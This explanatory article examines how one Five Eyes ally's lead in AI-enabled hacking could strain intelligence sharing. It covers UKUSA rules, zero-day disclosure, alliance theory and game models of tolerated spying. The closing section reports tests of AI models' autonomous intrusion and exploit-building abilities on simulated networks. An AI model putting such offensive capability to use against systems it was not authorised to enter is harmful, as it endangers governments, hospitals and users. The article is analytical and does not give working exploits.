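# How One Ally's Lead in AI-Enabled Hacking Strains Intelligence-Sharing Alliances

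## How states share intelligence and what an AI hacking lead is

An intelligence-sharing alliance is a standing arrangement in which states exchange secret information and often collect it together. The closest such alliance is the Five Eyes, made up of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Its members trade reports, connect computer systems, post staff in each other's headquarters and run much of the same commercial software. AI systems have lately become good enough at finding software flaws that one member could pull well ahead of the others at breaking into computers. The partners know that this member could use the same skill against their computers as well as an enemy's.

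Signals intelligence is the core of what the five share. A state gets it by intercepting electronic signals, including phone calls, emails, radio messages, and emissions such as radar that carry no message. States have stronger reasons to pool it than most other secrets. A listening post picks up only signals that pass near it, code-breaking takes people and machines that a small country cannot pay for, and one intercepted message can serve five governments as well as one. GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, told Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, for the committee's report *International Partnerships* (2023), that partners give it technical capability far beyond what Britain could afford alone.

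British and American codebreakers worked together during the Second World War, and on 5 March 1946 their governments signed the pact that became the UKUSA Agreement. They extended it to Canada in 1948 and to Australia and New Zealand in 1956. The most useful public text is *UKUSA Agreement* (1955), a revision that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ, declassified in 2010. Under it, the two sides exchange the products of six kinds of work on foreign communications, including collecting raw traffic, breaking ciphers and translating the results, "continuously, currently, and without request".

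Under the exceptions, a party needs the other's agreement to withhold a product, but it can withhold a method just by giving notice, with a description that in its own opinion conveys the significance of what it is withholding. A way into a computer is surely a method. So even if the 1950s text covers hacking at all (its drafters were thinking of wires and radio), a member that found a way in could keep it to itself by giving such notice. Either side may also end the whole agreement at any time on notice.

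Seventy years on, the agreement's text is a poor guide to the details of the sharing. Kim and Perlin (2019), in *Newly Disclosed NSA Documents Shed Further Light on Five Eyes Alliance*, examined records that a lawsuit had forced the American government to release. A 1985 NSA review found that the agreement's principles were intact, but that many appendices and side agreements had been added and a good deal of work was not covered by any document. By 1993, NSA staff thought that listing what they shared with Britain would take too many working hours, so they proposed listing what they did not share.

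The partners divide the work mostly by geography and long-held expertise. Some of it follows the daylight around the world, with image analysts at RAF Wyton in England handing a task to colleagues in Washington or St Louis, who pass it to Canada and then to Australia and New Zealand, who return it to Wyton. The same 1985 review recorded that GCHQ had "direct access to NSA computer systems". Each agency also takes in employees of the others, known as integrees, who work under the host's orders. The members acknowledge that they are not equal, and the chief of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, said so of his service's ties with the CIA in evidence to the parliamentary committee. Shared tools can also fail for several partners at once. After Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked many secret files in 2013, the British agencies suffered what they called "a severe dip in intelligence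 output".

States share less intelligence outside the Five Eyes. NATO members share intelligence for common defence, and each decides what to contribute. Leaked NSA papers describe a group called SIGINT Seniors Europe, which includes the Five Eyes and nine European countries: Belgium, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden. Ties between pairs of services are far more numerous and mostly secret. Britain's intelligence agencies and its Defence Intelligence staff each manage their own, and Defence Intelligence gives priority to Five Eyes and NATO allies. A country outside the Five Eyes may receive a great deal of intelligence on terrorism and none on another subject.

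### Who may see what, and who may pass it on

As a basic rule, the state that produces a piece of intelligence controls who sees it, in what form, and for what use. This leads to the third-party rule, under which a state that receives shared intelligence may not pass it on without the consent of the state that supplied it. If Denmark gives Norway a report, Norway may not show it to Sweden until Denmark agrees. A 1950 arrangement between Washington and London, which the US State Department has published, contains an early version of this principle. Each government had to seek the other's consent before releasing to a third nation anything the other had produced or they had produced together, but could freely release what it had produced alone.

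The rule protects sources, and without it few services would share anything sensitive. But a member that learns of a software flaw from one partner needs that partner's consent to warn another, even if the other's ministries run the same software.

Markings on documents record these decisions. American officials stamp some material "NOFORN" ("no foreign nationals"), which excludes the other four members along with everyone else. They mark other material as releasable to named partners. Kim and Perlin describe NSA rules that let a partner's staff into a database only if everything in it bears that partner's marking or the system can hide the rest. The agency also limits which posts partners' staff can hold. When a GCHQ official lobbied to place an integree in a certain NSA post, the agency refused because the post would have given GCHQ a view of operations that the NSA does not share.

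Dover (2020) argues in *Trust in Interstate Intelligence Sharing* that trust between the five depends on keeping to these classifications and protocols. That seems right for intelligence the partners choose to share, but markings and consent rules don't control what a partner takes without asking.

### Restraint on spying inside the Five Eyes

Officials of the five countries say they do not collect intelligence on each other. "We do not spy on Five Eyes countries," the chief of MI6 told the Intelligence and Security Committee, in a passage the government heavily redacted before publication. The Canadian government has written of a "long-standing convention" against targeting one another's communications. But Deeks (2014), in *No “No Spy” Agreements?*, looked for a written promise in the declassified UKUSA papers and found none, and President Obama had said two days earlier that the United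 States had no such agreement with any country.

The 1950s text contains something weaker. It defines a "foreign country" as any country except the United States and the Commonwealth, so the members' own communications fall outside the material they agreed to collect and share. That exclusion is not a promise never to collect them. Deeks suggests that the convention may be a gentleman's understanding. She also quotes the most careful official wording, which comes from the President's Review Group, a panel that advised Obama after the Snowden leaks. The group said that the United States has no formal agreements of this kind but has "arrangements or understandings" with a very small number of governments. Washington does publish some intelligence agreements as binding. Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* gives the example of a 1998 extension to the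 agreement on Pine Gap, the joint American and Australian base. No one has published a promise not to spy as a binding agreement.

A custom can have exceptions that only one side knows about. A 2005 NSA draft from the Snowden files, quoted in International Business Times' *UK Lets NSA Analyse and Store Phone Numbers of Innocent British Citizens*, records a "common understanding" that Britain and the United States will not target each other's citizens. The next sentence, which the NSA had marked to be kept from foreign governments, adds that the partners "reserved the right" to do so when it is in their national interest. The draft also allows for unilateral targeting of "second party communications systems", meaning those of the other four members. According to The Irish Times' *Secret deal was made to allow NSA store personal data on Britons*, the procedure was to apply even where the partner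 government had refused permission, and the partners were not to be told.

The South China Morning Post's *Secret document suggests US spies could eavesdrop on top allies' citizens* reported at the time that the NSA would not say whether the draft became policy or whether anyone had ever spied on Britain in this way. The draft is therefore no evidence of an actual operation, but it is decent evidence that some NSA staff thought the custom allowed exceptions and saw a partner's systems, as well as its people, as possible targets.

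Agencies also change the custom by quiet agreement. Until 2007 the NSA deleted the mobile numbers, emails and internet addresses of Britons that it had collected by accident while watching someone else. That year British officials let it keep them. Ministers may not know the terms. David Lange, a former prime minister of New Zealand, said he had no idea how far his country was tied into the network until he read a journalist's book about it.

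### Interception, legal orders and intrusion

A state that wants an ally's data has broadly three ways to get it. *Interception* means copying messages as they travel over a cable, a satellite link or the air. A *legal order* makes a company hand over data it stores or carries. *Intrusion* means breaking into the computer or network that holds the data.

Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the NSA collects communications by tapping the main lines of the internet and by obtaining them from service providers under government orders. In 2011 a judge found that it was acquiring more than 250 million internet communications a year under the programme, about 9 percent of them from the main lines. A court approves the general procedures once a year. For each email address or phone number that the NSA wants to follow, government lawyers check whether the user is probably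 a foreigner outside the United States and whether the case fits an approved category of intelligence. A Canadian in Canada or a German in Germany passes the first test. The programme also helps allies. The President's Review Group looked at 54 counterterrorism investigations in various countries that had prevented attacks, and Section 702 had contributed something to all but one.

Interception needs a cable or an antenna in the right place, and a legal order needs a company within reach of the state's courts. Good encryption limits the value of interception because the agency gets only scrambled text. Intrusion avoids these limits because the intruder can be anywhere, the company need never know, and the files on the target's own machine are usually readable, since the user has to read them. An intruder can also alter or delete data, or leave a hidden way back in that somebody else may later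 find. The need for skilled labour has held intrusion back, because people must find a way into each kind of system and then work through the network without setting off alarms. AI reduces the labour this takes.

### Flaws, zero-days and the choice to report or keep

Most intrusions start with a stolen password or a *vulnerability*, which is a mistake in software or its setup that lets an outsider do something the maker never intended. Code that takes advantage of a vulnerability is an *exploit*. Once the maker learns of the flaw, it can issue a fix, but users often install it much later. A *zero-day* is a flaw that the maker does not yet know about and so has had zero days to fix. Even a user who installs every update has little defence against one.

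An agency that finds a zero-day can report it or keep it. If it reports the flaw, the maker fixes it for everyone, including enemies, and the agency loses a way in. If it keeps the flaw, it can go on using it, but hospitals and ministries in its own country and allied countries stay exposed, and a hostile intelligence service may find the same flaw. Nobody knows in general how likely that is, and much of the argument over keeping flaws depends on it. Keeping them adds little risk if rivals seldom find the same ones, but leaves the agency's own country open to attack if they often do.

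The United States settles such cases through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in 2017. Officials from several departments weigh the value of a flaw for spying against the harm of leaving it open. On international partnerships, they consider what would happen to foreign relations if others learned that the United States had known about the flaw. Agreements with partners can also restrict what the government discloses, so if an ally shares a flaw under the usual rules on passing on information, the product's maker may never be told.

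Government offices in all five countries have used Microsoft Exchange, a mail server product. In early 2021, hackers whom Microsoft linked to the Chinese state were using four zero-days in Exchange to read mail and install backdoors. Microsoft issued fixes on 2 March, but by then these hackers and others who followed them had broken into tens of thousands of organisations worldwide. Victims included the Norwegian parliament and the European Banking Authority.

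If an allied agency had found those four flaws first, in the autumn of 2020, it could have told Microsoft, warned its partners privately, or said nothing and read the mail of any ministry that ran the product, friendly or not. A private warning is hard to act on when there is no fix to install and a leak would expose the secret. The most secret Five Eyes traffic runs on separate networks, so the flaws would have exposed ordinary government mail first. That mail still holds negotiating positions and staff lists, and an intruder can use one ministry's account to send a convincing message to another government.

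An *intrusion lead* is a large, lasting advantage that one ally has over the others in finding and using ways into computer systems. Here the advantage comes from AI, partly through finding zero-days that nobody else has and partly through speed. A skilled reader can see from a published fix where the mistake was, and an attacker who can build an exploit from it within hours will beat every office that takes a week to update. AI agents may also run many intrusions at once where human teams could manage a few. The lead is relative, so it shrinks if the partners get equally good tools. It also has a defensive use, because whoever finds a flaw can have it repaired for the whole alliance. The partners see only the flaws that the leader chooses to report, and they cannot tell how many it has kept.

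## What theory predicts when one ally can hack the others

Partners who cannot tell how many flaws the leader has kept secret must decide how to treat it without knowing what it does. Political scientists have written a lot about allies in this position, but very little of that work concerns hacking, and even less concerns AI. The work supports two opposite predictions. A lead in hacking gives the other members five reasons to distance themselves from the leader. It also gives them a strong reason to move closer, because the state that is best at breaking into computers has the best intelligence to share.

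### Five strains

The most obvious strain is *targeting of allies*. Every government holds secrets that its friends would like to read, such as what it will accept in a trade negotiation or what a third country has told it in confidence. The skilled labour required and the risk of getting caught discourage a capable ally from taking them, but an AI-based lead reduces both. Friendship alone has not prevented such spying in the past. Dover cites Operation Rubicon, in which American and West German intelligence used compromised cipher machines to read the government messages of enemies and friendly states, including NATO members. He presumes that the Five Eyes still spy on allies today, which is a reasonable guess. Even if the leader never touches a partner's systems, the partner can't rule it out, so it has to spend money on protection and act more cautiously.

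*Withholding of known flaws* happens when the leader finds a hole in software that all the allies use and doesn't tell them. The temptation probably grows with the lead, because officials of a state that is far ahead can reason that no enemy will find the same hole soon, so silence does the alliance little harm. That reasoning fails once an enemy catches up, and then the partners, who had no part in the decision, bear much of the damage.

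*Dependence on the leader* requires no bad conduct. If the leader's tools catch intruders better than anyone else's, it makes sense for a small ally to use them and spend its own money elsewhere. After some years the ally has few people who could do the work alone, and the leader can cut off access or hint that it might. The Cipher Brief's *Trump and Europe's Intelligence Sharing Problem* describes European governments as already dependent on Washington for essential intelligence and urges them to prepare for a rupture. If Washington also had a lead in AI, they could come to depend on it to defend their own computers too.

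The strain of *lost bargaining weight* arises when what partners give in exchange for what they receive loses value. A small state can get a lot in return for material from a listening post or a network of agents because the leader can't get it elsewhere. Once the leader can copy the files straight from the target's machine, the partner has less to offer and less standing to complain. The loss will vary from partner to partner, because hacking does not replace an antenna near a missile range or an agent who hears what nobody writes down. Webb (2010), reviewing political scientist James Igoe Walsh's *The International Politics of Intelligence Sharing*, noted that Washington sometimes needs particular information so badly, and finds so few partners able to supply it, that it ceases to be the dominant side despite its resources.

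The remaining strain comes from *unannounced operations through allied networks*. Hostile hackers often work through rented or hijacked servers in friendly countries, so a leader chasing them may break into a machine in Frankfurt or Toronto without asking the German or Canadian government, because asking takes time, reveals the operation to more people and risks a refusal. The partner may then find the leader's code in a domestic company's system and spend weeks responding to it as an enemy intrusion. It may also suffer retaliation for an operation it did not carry out. If AI agents let the leader run many more intrusions at once, such cases will become more common.

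### Why a lead may bring allies closer

All five strains concern the risks of one ally's lead, which partners will weigh against its benefits. As the leader gets better at intrusion, its reports become more useful. Weaker members gain the most from those reports in an alliance whose members expect to share most of what they collect. The leader can also warn partners of intruders and get security flaws fixed for everyone. A state with no hope of matching the leader therefore has good reason to stay close to it.

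After the Snowden leaks of 2013, for example, German politicians demanded for months either a "No Spy" agreement or a relationship like that of the Five Eyes, according to *Rethinking Trust*, Jobs's essay on American and German intelligence ties. The government was thus seeking closer ties with the NSA and its partners just after learning that the NSA was monitoring German citizens and apparently the chancellor's phone. Jobs thought the demand unconstitutional and unrealistic, and suspected that official indignation served partly to distract voters from Berlin's own role. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what German officials wanted, but it suggests that discovering an ally's spying need not push a state away.

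The two predictions are compatible because a lead increases both what the partners can gain from the leader and the harm the leader can do to them. Walsh developed his theory for cases like this, where sharing is valuable and betrayal would be damaging.

### Defection and hierarchy

Walsh (2007), in *Defection and Hierarchy in International Intelligence Sharing*, asks how states share secrets with partners who may cheat, or *defect*. A state that sends intelligence can defect by inventing it, withholding it, or claiming better sources than it has. A state that receives intelligence can defect by passing it to a third country, on purpose or because a foreign spy works in its ranks.

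Partners seldom catch each other passing false or slanted intelligence. Governments want intelligence because they are unsure what is happening, so they are badly placed to notice a false report. They mostly receive analysis, which is easier to slant than raw material. Agencies conceal their sources even from other agencies of the same government, so a foreign recipient has little chance of checking them. Cheating is also less likely to damage a state's reputation than it is in trade, because the victim can hardly accuse its partner in public without revealing the secrets at issue.

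Specialisation makes the problem worse because the most valuable partners can also do the most harm. Walsh imagines two states watching the same country, one with high-resolution photographs and the other with agents inside the government. Each learns more than it could alone, but loses half of that intelligence if the other stops sharing.

Walsh argues that states often solve this problem through *hierarchy*, in which a dominant state makes the main decisions and subordinate states accept its supervision. The dominant state interprets the agreement, monitors compliance, and may punish defection. The subordinate gives up the right to retaliate and receives intelligence, money or protection in return. Supervision is expensive, and unpleasant for the subordinate, so Walsh expects hierarchy only where sharing brings large gains, defection would do serious harm, and supervision is affordable.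 A state that trusts that its partner's interests align with its own will accept a looser arrangement.

He tested this on American dealings with West Germany and Britain early in the Cold War. Reinhard Gehlen, who had headed the German army's intelligence on the eastern front, rebuilt his staff after 1945 under American supervision. His organisation questioned refugees from the east, came to run most of the listening posts with German crews, and recruited agents in places where the Americans had few. The Americans needed this intelligence but had reasons for distrust. Some of the staff were former Nazis open to blackmail, Soviet agents might have got in, and German politicians might still accept neutrality in return for reunification. So the CIA kept officers in every department, took all the reports, set the targets, and insisted on knowing the names of the staff. It forbade collection inside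 West Germany, while US Army intelligence ran counter-intelligence operations against the organisation. This lasted until shortly after West Germany joined NATO in 1955, when the organisation became the country's foreign intelligence service. AICGS's *Trust but Verify* (2014) reports a talk in which Jobs likewise described an explicit hierarchy, with West Germany dependent on American willingness to cooperate.

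Britain is a harder test for the theory, because its interests were so close to America's that hierarchy should have been unnecessary. Walsh finds less hierarchy there, but still some. American staff at sites in Britain and its territories had direct access to most of the raw signals, Washington paid far more of the costs, and common rules limited who could see shared material. The discovery of Soviet spies in British service did not end the arrangement, because American officials knew Moscow had penetrated their own government too.

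Walsh's German case is stronger than his British one. He concedes that an occupied country could hardly refuse, but answers that Washington could have built a purely American service there and chose to pay for a German one instead. In the British case, some of what he counts as hierarchy, such as limits on who may read a report, looks more like a precaution that two equals would take. His records are mostly American and he concentrates on American decisions, so we learn much less from his evidence about how the other states dealt with their doubts about the dominant one than about how it dealt with its doubts about them.

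### A promise the partners cannot check

Supervision in Walsh's cases runs one way, with CIA officers sitting in Gehlen's departments but none of Gehlen's men sitting in the CIA's. Walsh says the dominant state must reassure the subordinate state that it will not exploit its position. It can do so by letting each side specialise or by building things jointly, such as listening posts, because both give the weaker state something it could withhold. In Britain's case, he adds, the partners expect to share most of what they collect, so an American attempt to hold intelligence back would be a clear signal that Washington was ignoring British interests.

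None of these safeguards works well against an ally with a lead in hacking. The alarm would alert Britain only if Britain could see that intelligence was being withheld, and Walsh himself says withholding is one of the hardest things to see. If the leader hacked a British ministry, London would know nothing unless its defenders caught the intruder. A joint listening post is on the partner's soil and staffed partly by the partner's technicians, but software that finds flaws can run in the leader's own data centres, where no partner sees what its operators target. Specialisation gives the partner leverage only while the leader needs what the partner specialises in, and the partner loses bargaining weight when that need shrinks.

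Walsh also left open whether the pact between Washington and London barred them from intercepting each other's communications, though he thought they had apparently agreed not to run covert political operations against each other or recruit each other's nationals. Washington declassified the text after he wrote, and Deeks found no ban on interception in it, as the previous section recounts.

The leader could try to make its promise not to hack its partners checkable in three ways, but each would let them observe some good conduct without ruling out bad conduct elsewhere. It could report more software flaws. Each report gives up a way into other systems, so a steady flow of them is real evidence of goodwill, but it can't show how many flaws remain. The leader could take partners' staff into its hacking units, but it would choose their posts, as the NSA does with GCHQ's staff, and so decide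 what they see. It could open its logs, but it writes them, and nothing stops it from keeping a second set of tools.

Walsh's premises therefore suggest that as the leader's tools grow more valuable, it will want tighter control over the partners who use them, while the partners lose influence over it. Walsh did not draw this conclusion himself. Whether the partners accept this arrangement depends on what they get in return. Webb's reading of the 2009 book suggests they often will, since he thinks shared interests matter more than trust between nations, even if trust matters a great deal to officers in the field. In the book's French case, Washington saw little value in the exchange and doubted its partner, and no working relationship formed. In Colombia, it wanted help against drug cartels, but its interest fluctuated and it committed few resources, so sharing stayed limited.

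### Trust and reliance

Much writing on alliances treats trust and reliance as the same thing, but a lead in hacking may affect them differently. *Trans-atlantic (mis)trust in perspective* (Pesu and Sinkkonen, 2023) follows an earlier scholar in defining *trust* as the belief that others will not harm you when your interests are in their hands. *Reliance* is the conduct of building others' help into your plans, which you may do simply because nobody else can provide it. The CIA relied on Gehlen's reports for years, but James Critchfield, the CIA officer who investigated the value of Gehlen's organisation, later wrote that life with the agency would have been much easier for Gehlen had there been mutual trust from the start.

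Pesu and Sinkkonen also divide trust into two kinds. *General trust* covers the relationship as a whole and grows out of shared interests, institutions and identity. *Specific trust* concerns one matter, such as whether Denmark trusts the United States to defend it or to stay out of its ministries' email. The two can differ for a long time, though a breach on one matter may weaken trust on others. Pesu and Sinkkonen also argue that trust within NATO is asymmetric. The United States could manage without any one European ally, while a European state that lost the United States might lose its security altogether. Europeans have therefore worried about whether Washington would come to their aid, and Americans about whether Europeans would pay their share and follow their lead.

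Their test case is Donald Trump's first term. Trust in the president's commitment to NATO fell to a historic low. Emmanuel Macron called the alliance "brain dead", and an Estonian minister spoke of preparing a Plan B. Yet European governments did little to *hedge*, which means taking their own precautions in case an ally lets them down, such as spending much more on defence. Pesu and Sinkkonen explain this partly by Europeans mistrusting the president more than the American state, and partly by what that state kept doing, such as raising its budget for deterrence in Europe from $3.4 billion in 2017 to $6.5 billion in 2019. General trust survived, in their view, and NATO kept working.

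This suggests that allies may distrust the leader on hacking but keep cooperating on other matters. But the case covers only Trump's first term, when Europeans could hope for a change at the next election, and Pesu and Sinkkonen wrote before he returned to office in 2025. A lead in hacking would not end with a change of president. Mistrust over hacking would also fall on the American agencies themselves, whose steadiness reassured Europeans during that first term.

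Pesu and Sinkkonen (2019), in *Managing Transatlantic (Mis)trust*, list observable signs of trust between states. A trusting state gives its partner discretion and supervises it lightly, while a mistrustful one hedges against it. These signs are harder to apply when one ally leads in hacking, because that ally gains discretion over the others' secrets that they never granted. The others' trust would show in how far they open their networks to the leader, whether they store their most sensitive files where it can reach them, and how hard they look for intruders. The volume of intelligence they exchange is a poor measure, because a state with no alternative will keep exchanging it whether or not it trusts the leader.

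Intelligence practitioners seem to mean something narrower by trust. Jobs quotes a saying that "there are friendly countries, but no friendly intelligence services", and argues that the Americans took their leap of faith with Gehlen out of strategic calculation, because they feared the Soviet Union more than they disliked his past. She would reserve moral trust for dealings between people and treat trust between states as a foreign policy tool for expressing willingness to cooperate. Dover thinks trust between allies rests on procedures, and that European trust in those procedures is conditional, since Europeans took nearly a decade to conclude arrangements with Washington on airline passenger records. He also distinguishes trust in an ally from trust in the equipment that carries its messages, which was the issue when the Five Eyes disagreed over the Chinese company Huawei's part in their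 5G networks. If one ally took the lead in hacking, the others would have the same worry about any equipment and software it could get into.

Sociological research is more optimistic about cooperation. Tuinier, Brocades Zaalberg and Rietjens (2022), in *The Social Ties that Bind*, accept that a service can never be sure a partner will reciprocate, and study how trust helps with that dilemma. The Cipher Brief traces trust between services to shared circumstances, similar espionage cultures and personal relationships. According to CIPS's *5 Myths About the Five Eyes*, such human ties can limit the damage when politicians fall out, although political divergence sometimes does reduce sharing. It isn't clear that they would limit the damage from an intrusion by the partner service itself. Trust might survive more easily if an officer's counterpart didn't know about the intrusion, but the officer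 may suspect that the counterpart knew and said nothing.

### Abandonment and entrapment

An ally that suspects the leader of hacking it has to decide how forcefully to say so. Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, described the dilemma that makes this hard. A state that backs its ally firmly risks *entrapment*, in which the ally drags it into a conflict over interests it does not share. A state that keeps its distance risks *abandonment*, in which the ally deserts it or fails to help when needed. Reducing one risk tends to increase the other.

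Snyder also thought that bargaining power follows what he called the balance of dependence. Before 1914, France tightened its alliance with Russia by promising more, since it needed Russia more than Russia needed France. The balance with Britain favoured France, which extracted a firmer promise from London. In NATO, the Europeans depended directly on the United States for their defence, while the United States depended on them only indirectly, because it wanted to contain the Soviet Union.

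An intrusion lead tips that balance further, which should make allies less willing to complain. A government that finds the leader in its networks must weigh its anger against the risk that the leader will share less, warn it later, or take less interest in its defence. The weaker its position, the less forcefully it will complain. Pesu and Sinkkonen note that the allies nearest Russia are the most exposed to abandonment, so if Snyder is right, Estonia should protest an American intrusion more quietly than Spain would. Such a government may therefore resent an intrusion even if it says nothing.

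Scholars have mostly treated entrapment as a worry for the stronger ally. RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* reports that scholars have found no war in which the United States fought because its commitment had emboldened an ally to behave aggressively. That finding doesn't address a weak state's fear of being entrapped by a strong one. Peh, Park and Paik (2026) argue that weaker allies can also fear entrapment when the stronger ally's actions endanger them, and that they have little control over those actions. Hacking through allied networks fits this description closely. A country could suffer retaliation for an operation that passed through its servers even if its government neither approved nor knew of it. Diplomatic distance alone cannot lower that risk, because the servers would still be in the country.

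### Reel in or let swim

Allies may also tolerate each other's spying because it suits them. *Tolerated spying* is espionage between friendly states that both sides know about and choose not to act on while it stays within limits. *Spies in a Barrel* (bin Oslan and Johnson, 2024) models it as a game between two states. Each state has a case officer, who spies on the other state, and an executive, who decides what to do about the other state's spies.

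In each period, each officer chooses an effort *x* between 0 and 1, which can represent the size of a spy network, the value of its targets, or the risks it takes. The officer gains *x* and the other state's executive loses *x*. Effort also equals the probability of discovery, so an officer who chooses *x* = 1 is certain to be caught. An executive who discovers the spying has two options. "Reel In" ends both the spying in both directions and the game. "Let Swim" allows both to continue and gives the executive a benefit *α*, between 0 and 1, which represents the trade or cooperation that a public quarrel would have endangered. All players value the next period at a fraction *δ* of the present one, so a higher *δ* means more patience. Executives can't order their own officers to hold back, a deliberate assumption based on the view that intelligence services tend to act independently.

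An executive who reels in suffers this period's loss, −*x*, and nothing afterwards. One who lets the spy swim gets *α* − *x* now and expects *xα* − *x* in each later period, because the benefit arrives only when there is another discovery to overlook. Setting the two totals equal gives the most spying that an executive will ignore:

x* = α(1 − δ) / (δ(1 − α))

An officer who keeps to this limit goes on collecting x* for ever, which is worth x*/(1 − δ). An officer who goes all out collects 1, once. Holding back is therefore worth it when

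δ ≤ α / (1 − α)

If this is true for both states, they can settle into an Open Secrets equilibrium, in which each spies up to the limit and overlooks the other's spying. If δ is 0.9, the executives overlook a spying effort of 0.11 when α is 0.5 and 0.44 when α is 0.8. When α is 0.4, the condition fails, the officers take what they can, and relations break down. Friends have more to lose from a quarrel, so they tolerate more spying than rivals do.

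The paper, since published in the *Journal of Theoretical Politics* as *Spies in a barrel* (2025), illustrates this result with examples but does not test it statistically. Its main modern example is Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer whom an American court convicted in 2021 of trying to steal aviation secrets, while trade with China continued. The case shows a state tolerating a rival's wider spying for the sake of trade, but the extension to allies is based on the algebra.

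Some of the results depend on modelling choices. In the August 2024 draft, patient states find it harder to keep open secrets, because an executive who looks far ahead expects a long run of losses to spying but receives α only in periods with a discovery. If the executive instead received α in every period that the friendship lasted, the limit would become α/δ, and at δ = 0.9 any α above 0.09 would sustain the arrangement. Patience would then mostly help, as it does in most models of cooperation.

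The draft also assumes that the public dislikes seeing its own state's spies exposed, which lowers the payoff of the executive who sent them by γ. This makes tolerance harder to sustain. With α = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, a γ of 0.1 is enough to end the arrangement. If executives punish only when they reel in, they can make officers hold back when they otherwise would not, but they end up overlooking more because punishing also lowers their own payoff. According to the draft, punishing every detected spy can also rescue a failing arrangement. Its formula implies the reverse, because the condition becomes δ ≤ α/(1 − α + β), which gets harder to meet as the punishment β grows. In any case, hackers who work from their own country are hard to punish.

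The assumption that matters most for an intrusion lead is that the chance of discovery rises with effort. A lead breaks that link, because the leader can take a great deal with little risk. Suppose the chance of discovery were only a tenth of the effort, a case that bin Oslan and Johnson do not consider. With δ at 0.9, an officer who went all out could expect about 5.3 in total before someone ended the game. An officer who respected the limit could get at most about 1.2, however much the two states valued their friendship, so the tolerated level would no longer restrain anybody.

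### A worked example of restraint

A simpler game, devised for this reference, shows how much detection and punishment each matter. The leader gets a benefit *B* from the alliance in every period, and an extra *G* by spying past the tolerated limit. Its partners catch this spying with probability *p* in a given period. If they do, the spying stops and the leader permanently loses a share *s* of *B*, where *s* = 1 means the alliance ends. The discount factor *δ* works as before.

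One more period of excess spying brings G at once. It also brings a probability p of losing sB in every later period, and that stream of losses is worth δsB/(1 − δ) today. Restraint pays when the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

δ · p · s · B ≥ (1 − δ) · G

If δ = 0.9 and G = 0.5B, meaning the extra spying is worth half as much as the alliance, the condition becomes p × s ≥ 0.056.

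| Share of the benefit lost (s) | Detection needed for restraint | Detection at 20% | Detection at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% | restraint pays | spying pays |
| 0.5 | 11.1% | restraint pays | spying pays |
| 0.25 | 22.2% | spying pays | spying pays |
| 0.1 | 55.6% | spying pays | spying pays |

If an AI lead cuts the chance of detection in each period from 20% to 2%, even the threat of ending the alliance no longer deters the leader from hacking its partners, because it can expect to go about fifty periods before getting caught instead of about five. A partner that would take away only a tenth of the alliance's benefit would not deter the leader even at the original 20%, and allied reactions to the 2013 revelations were closer to that than to ending the alliance. If punishment was always so mild, either something other than fear of getting caught held the leader back, or it wasn't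 holding back.

The numbers are invented, and some of the results depend on them. A more patient leader, with δ above about 0.96, would hold back even at 2% if it stood to lose everything. A larger B also favors restraint, and Germany's exit from the Rubicon operation may be an example of B growing. Dover suggests that Germany may have left because, with the Cold War over and Europe integrating, it had too much to lose if caught reading the messages of fellow EU members.

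Several things that the game holds fixed would change as the lead grows. The gain G should rise, since better tools collect more. The partners choose the punishment s, and withdrawing hurts them more the more they depend on the leader, so a threat to end the alliance may not be believable. However, a leader with many allies could damage its relations with all of them if one catches it hacking. Partners with good AI tools might also raise p again, although finding an intruder is easier than proving who sent it, and a wrong accusation does harm that the game leaves out.

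A technical lead also doesn't prevent leaks. Snowden exposed the NSA's surveillance in 2013, and reporters exposed Rubicon in 2020, decades after it began. The chance of such exposure keeps p above some minimum however good the leader's hacking tools are, though exposure may come too late to matter to the officials who decided to spy. The game also leaves out partners who share less on suspicion alone. If they would punish the leader whether or not it spied, it would gain nothing by holding back. The game omits laws and officials' scruples too, which could restrain the leader even if nobody would ever find out.

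## How large the AI hacking lead is, who holds it and how long it lasts

The games in the previous section assume a leader whose hacking tools are far better than its partners'. Public tests show roughly how far ahead the best American AI models are, although they measure companies' products, which may differ from what an intelligence agency uses. Much of the 2026 testing concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April. Anthropic thought the model's hacking skills were too dangerous for general release, so it gave access only to selected organisations, which could use it to find and fix flaws in important software first, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

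### What the tests found

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, began testing models for hacking ability in 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a small target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert-level exercise. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time.

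A real intrusion takes many such steps in a row, so AISI also built a simulated company network of about 20 machines, called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not finish a second network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part rather than in those systems.

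AISI later received a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, while GPT-5.5, from the American company OpenAI, finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Anthropic made the improvement without launching a new model, so a customer with the latest internal version could be well ahead of anything outsiders have tested.

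AISI also estimates the longest task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that models can complete with 80 percent reliability. In February 2026 it found that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat that trend, but AISI could not tell by how much. AISI's longest task takes a human 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks every time.

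In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which separates finding a flaw from building an exploit for it. To measure the second skill, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit-building, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. One of the harder benchmarks, ExploitBench, describes 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and grades how much control a model can gain from each.

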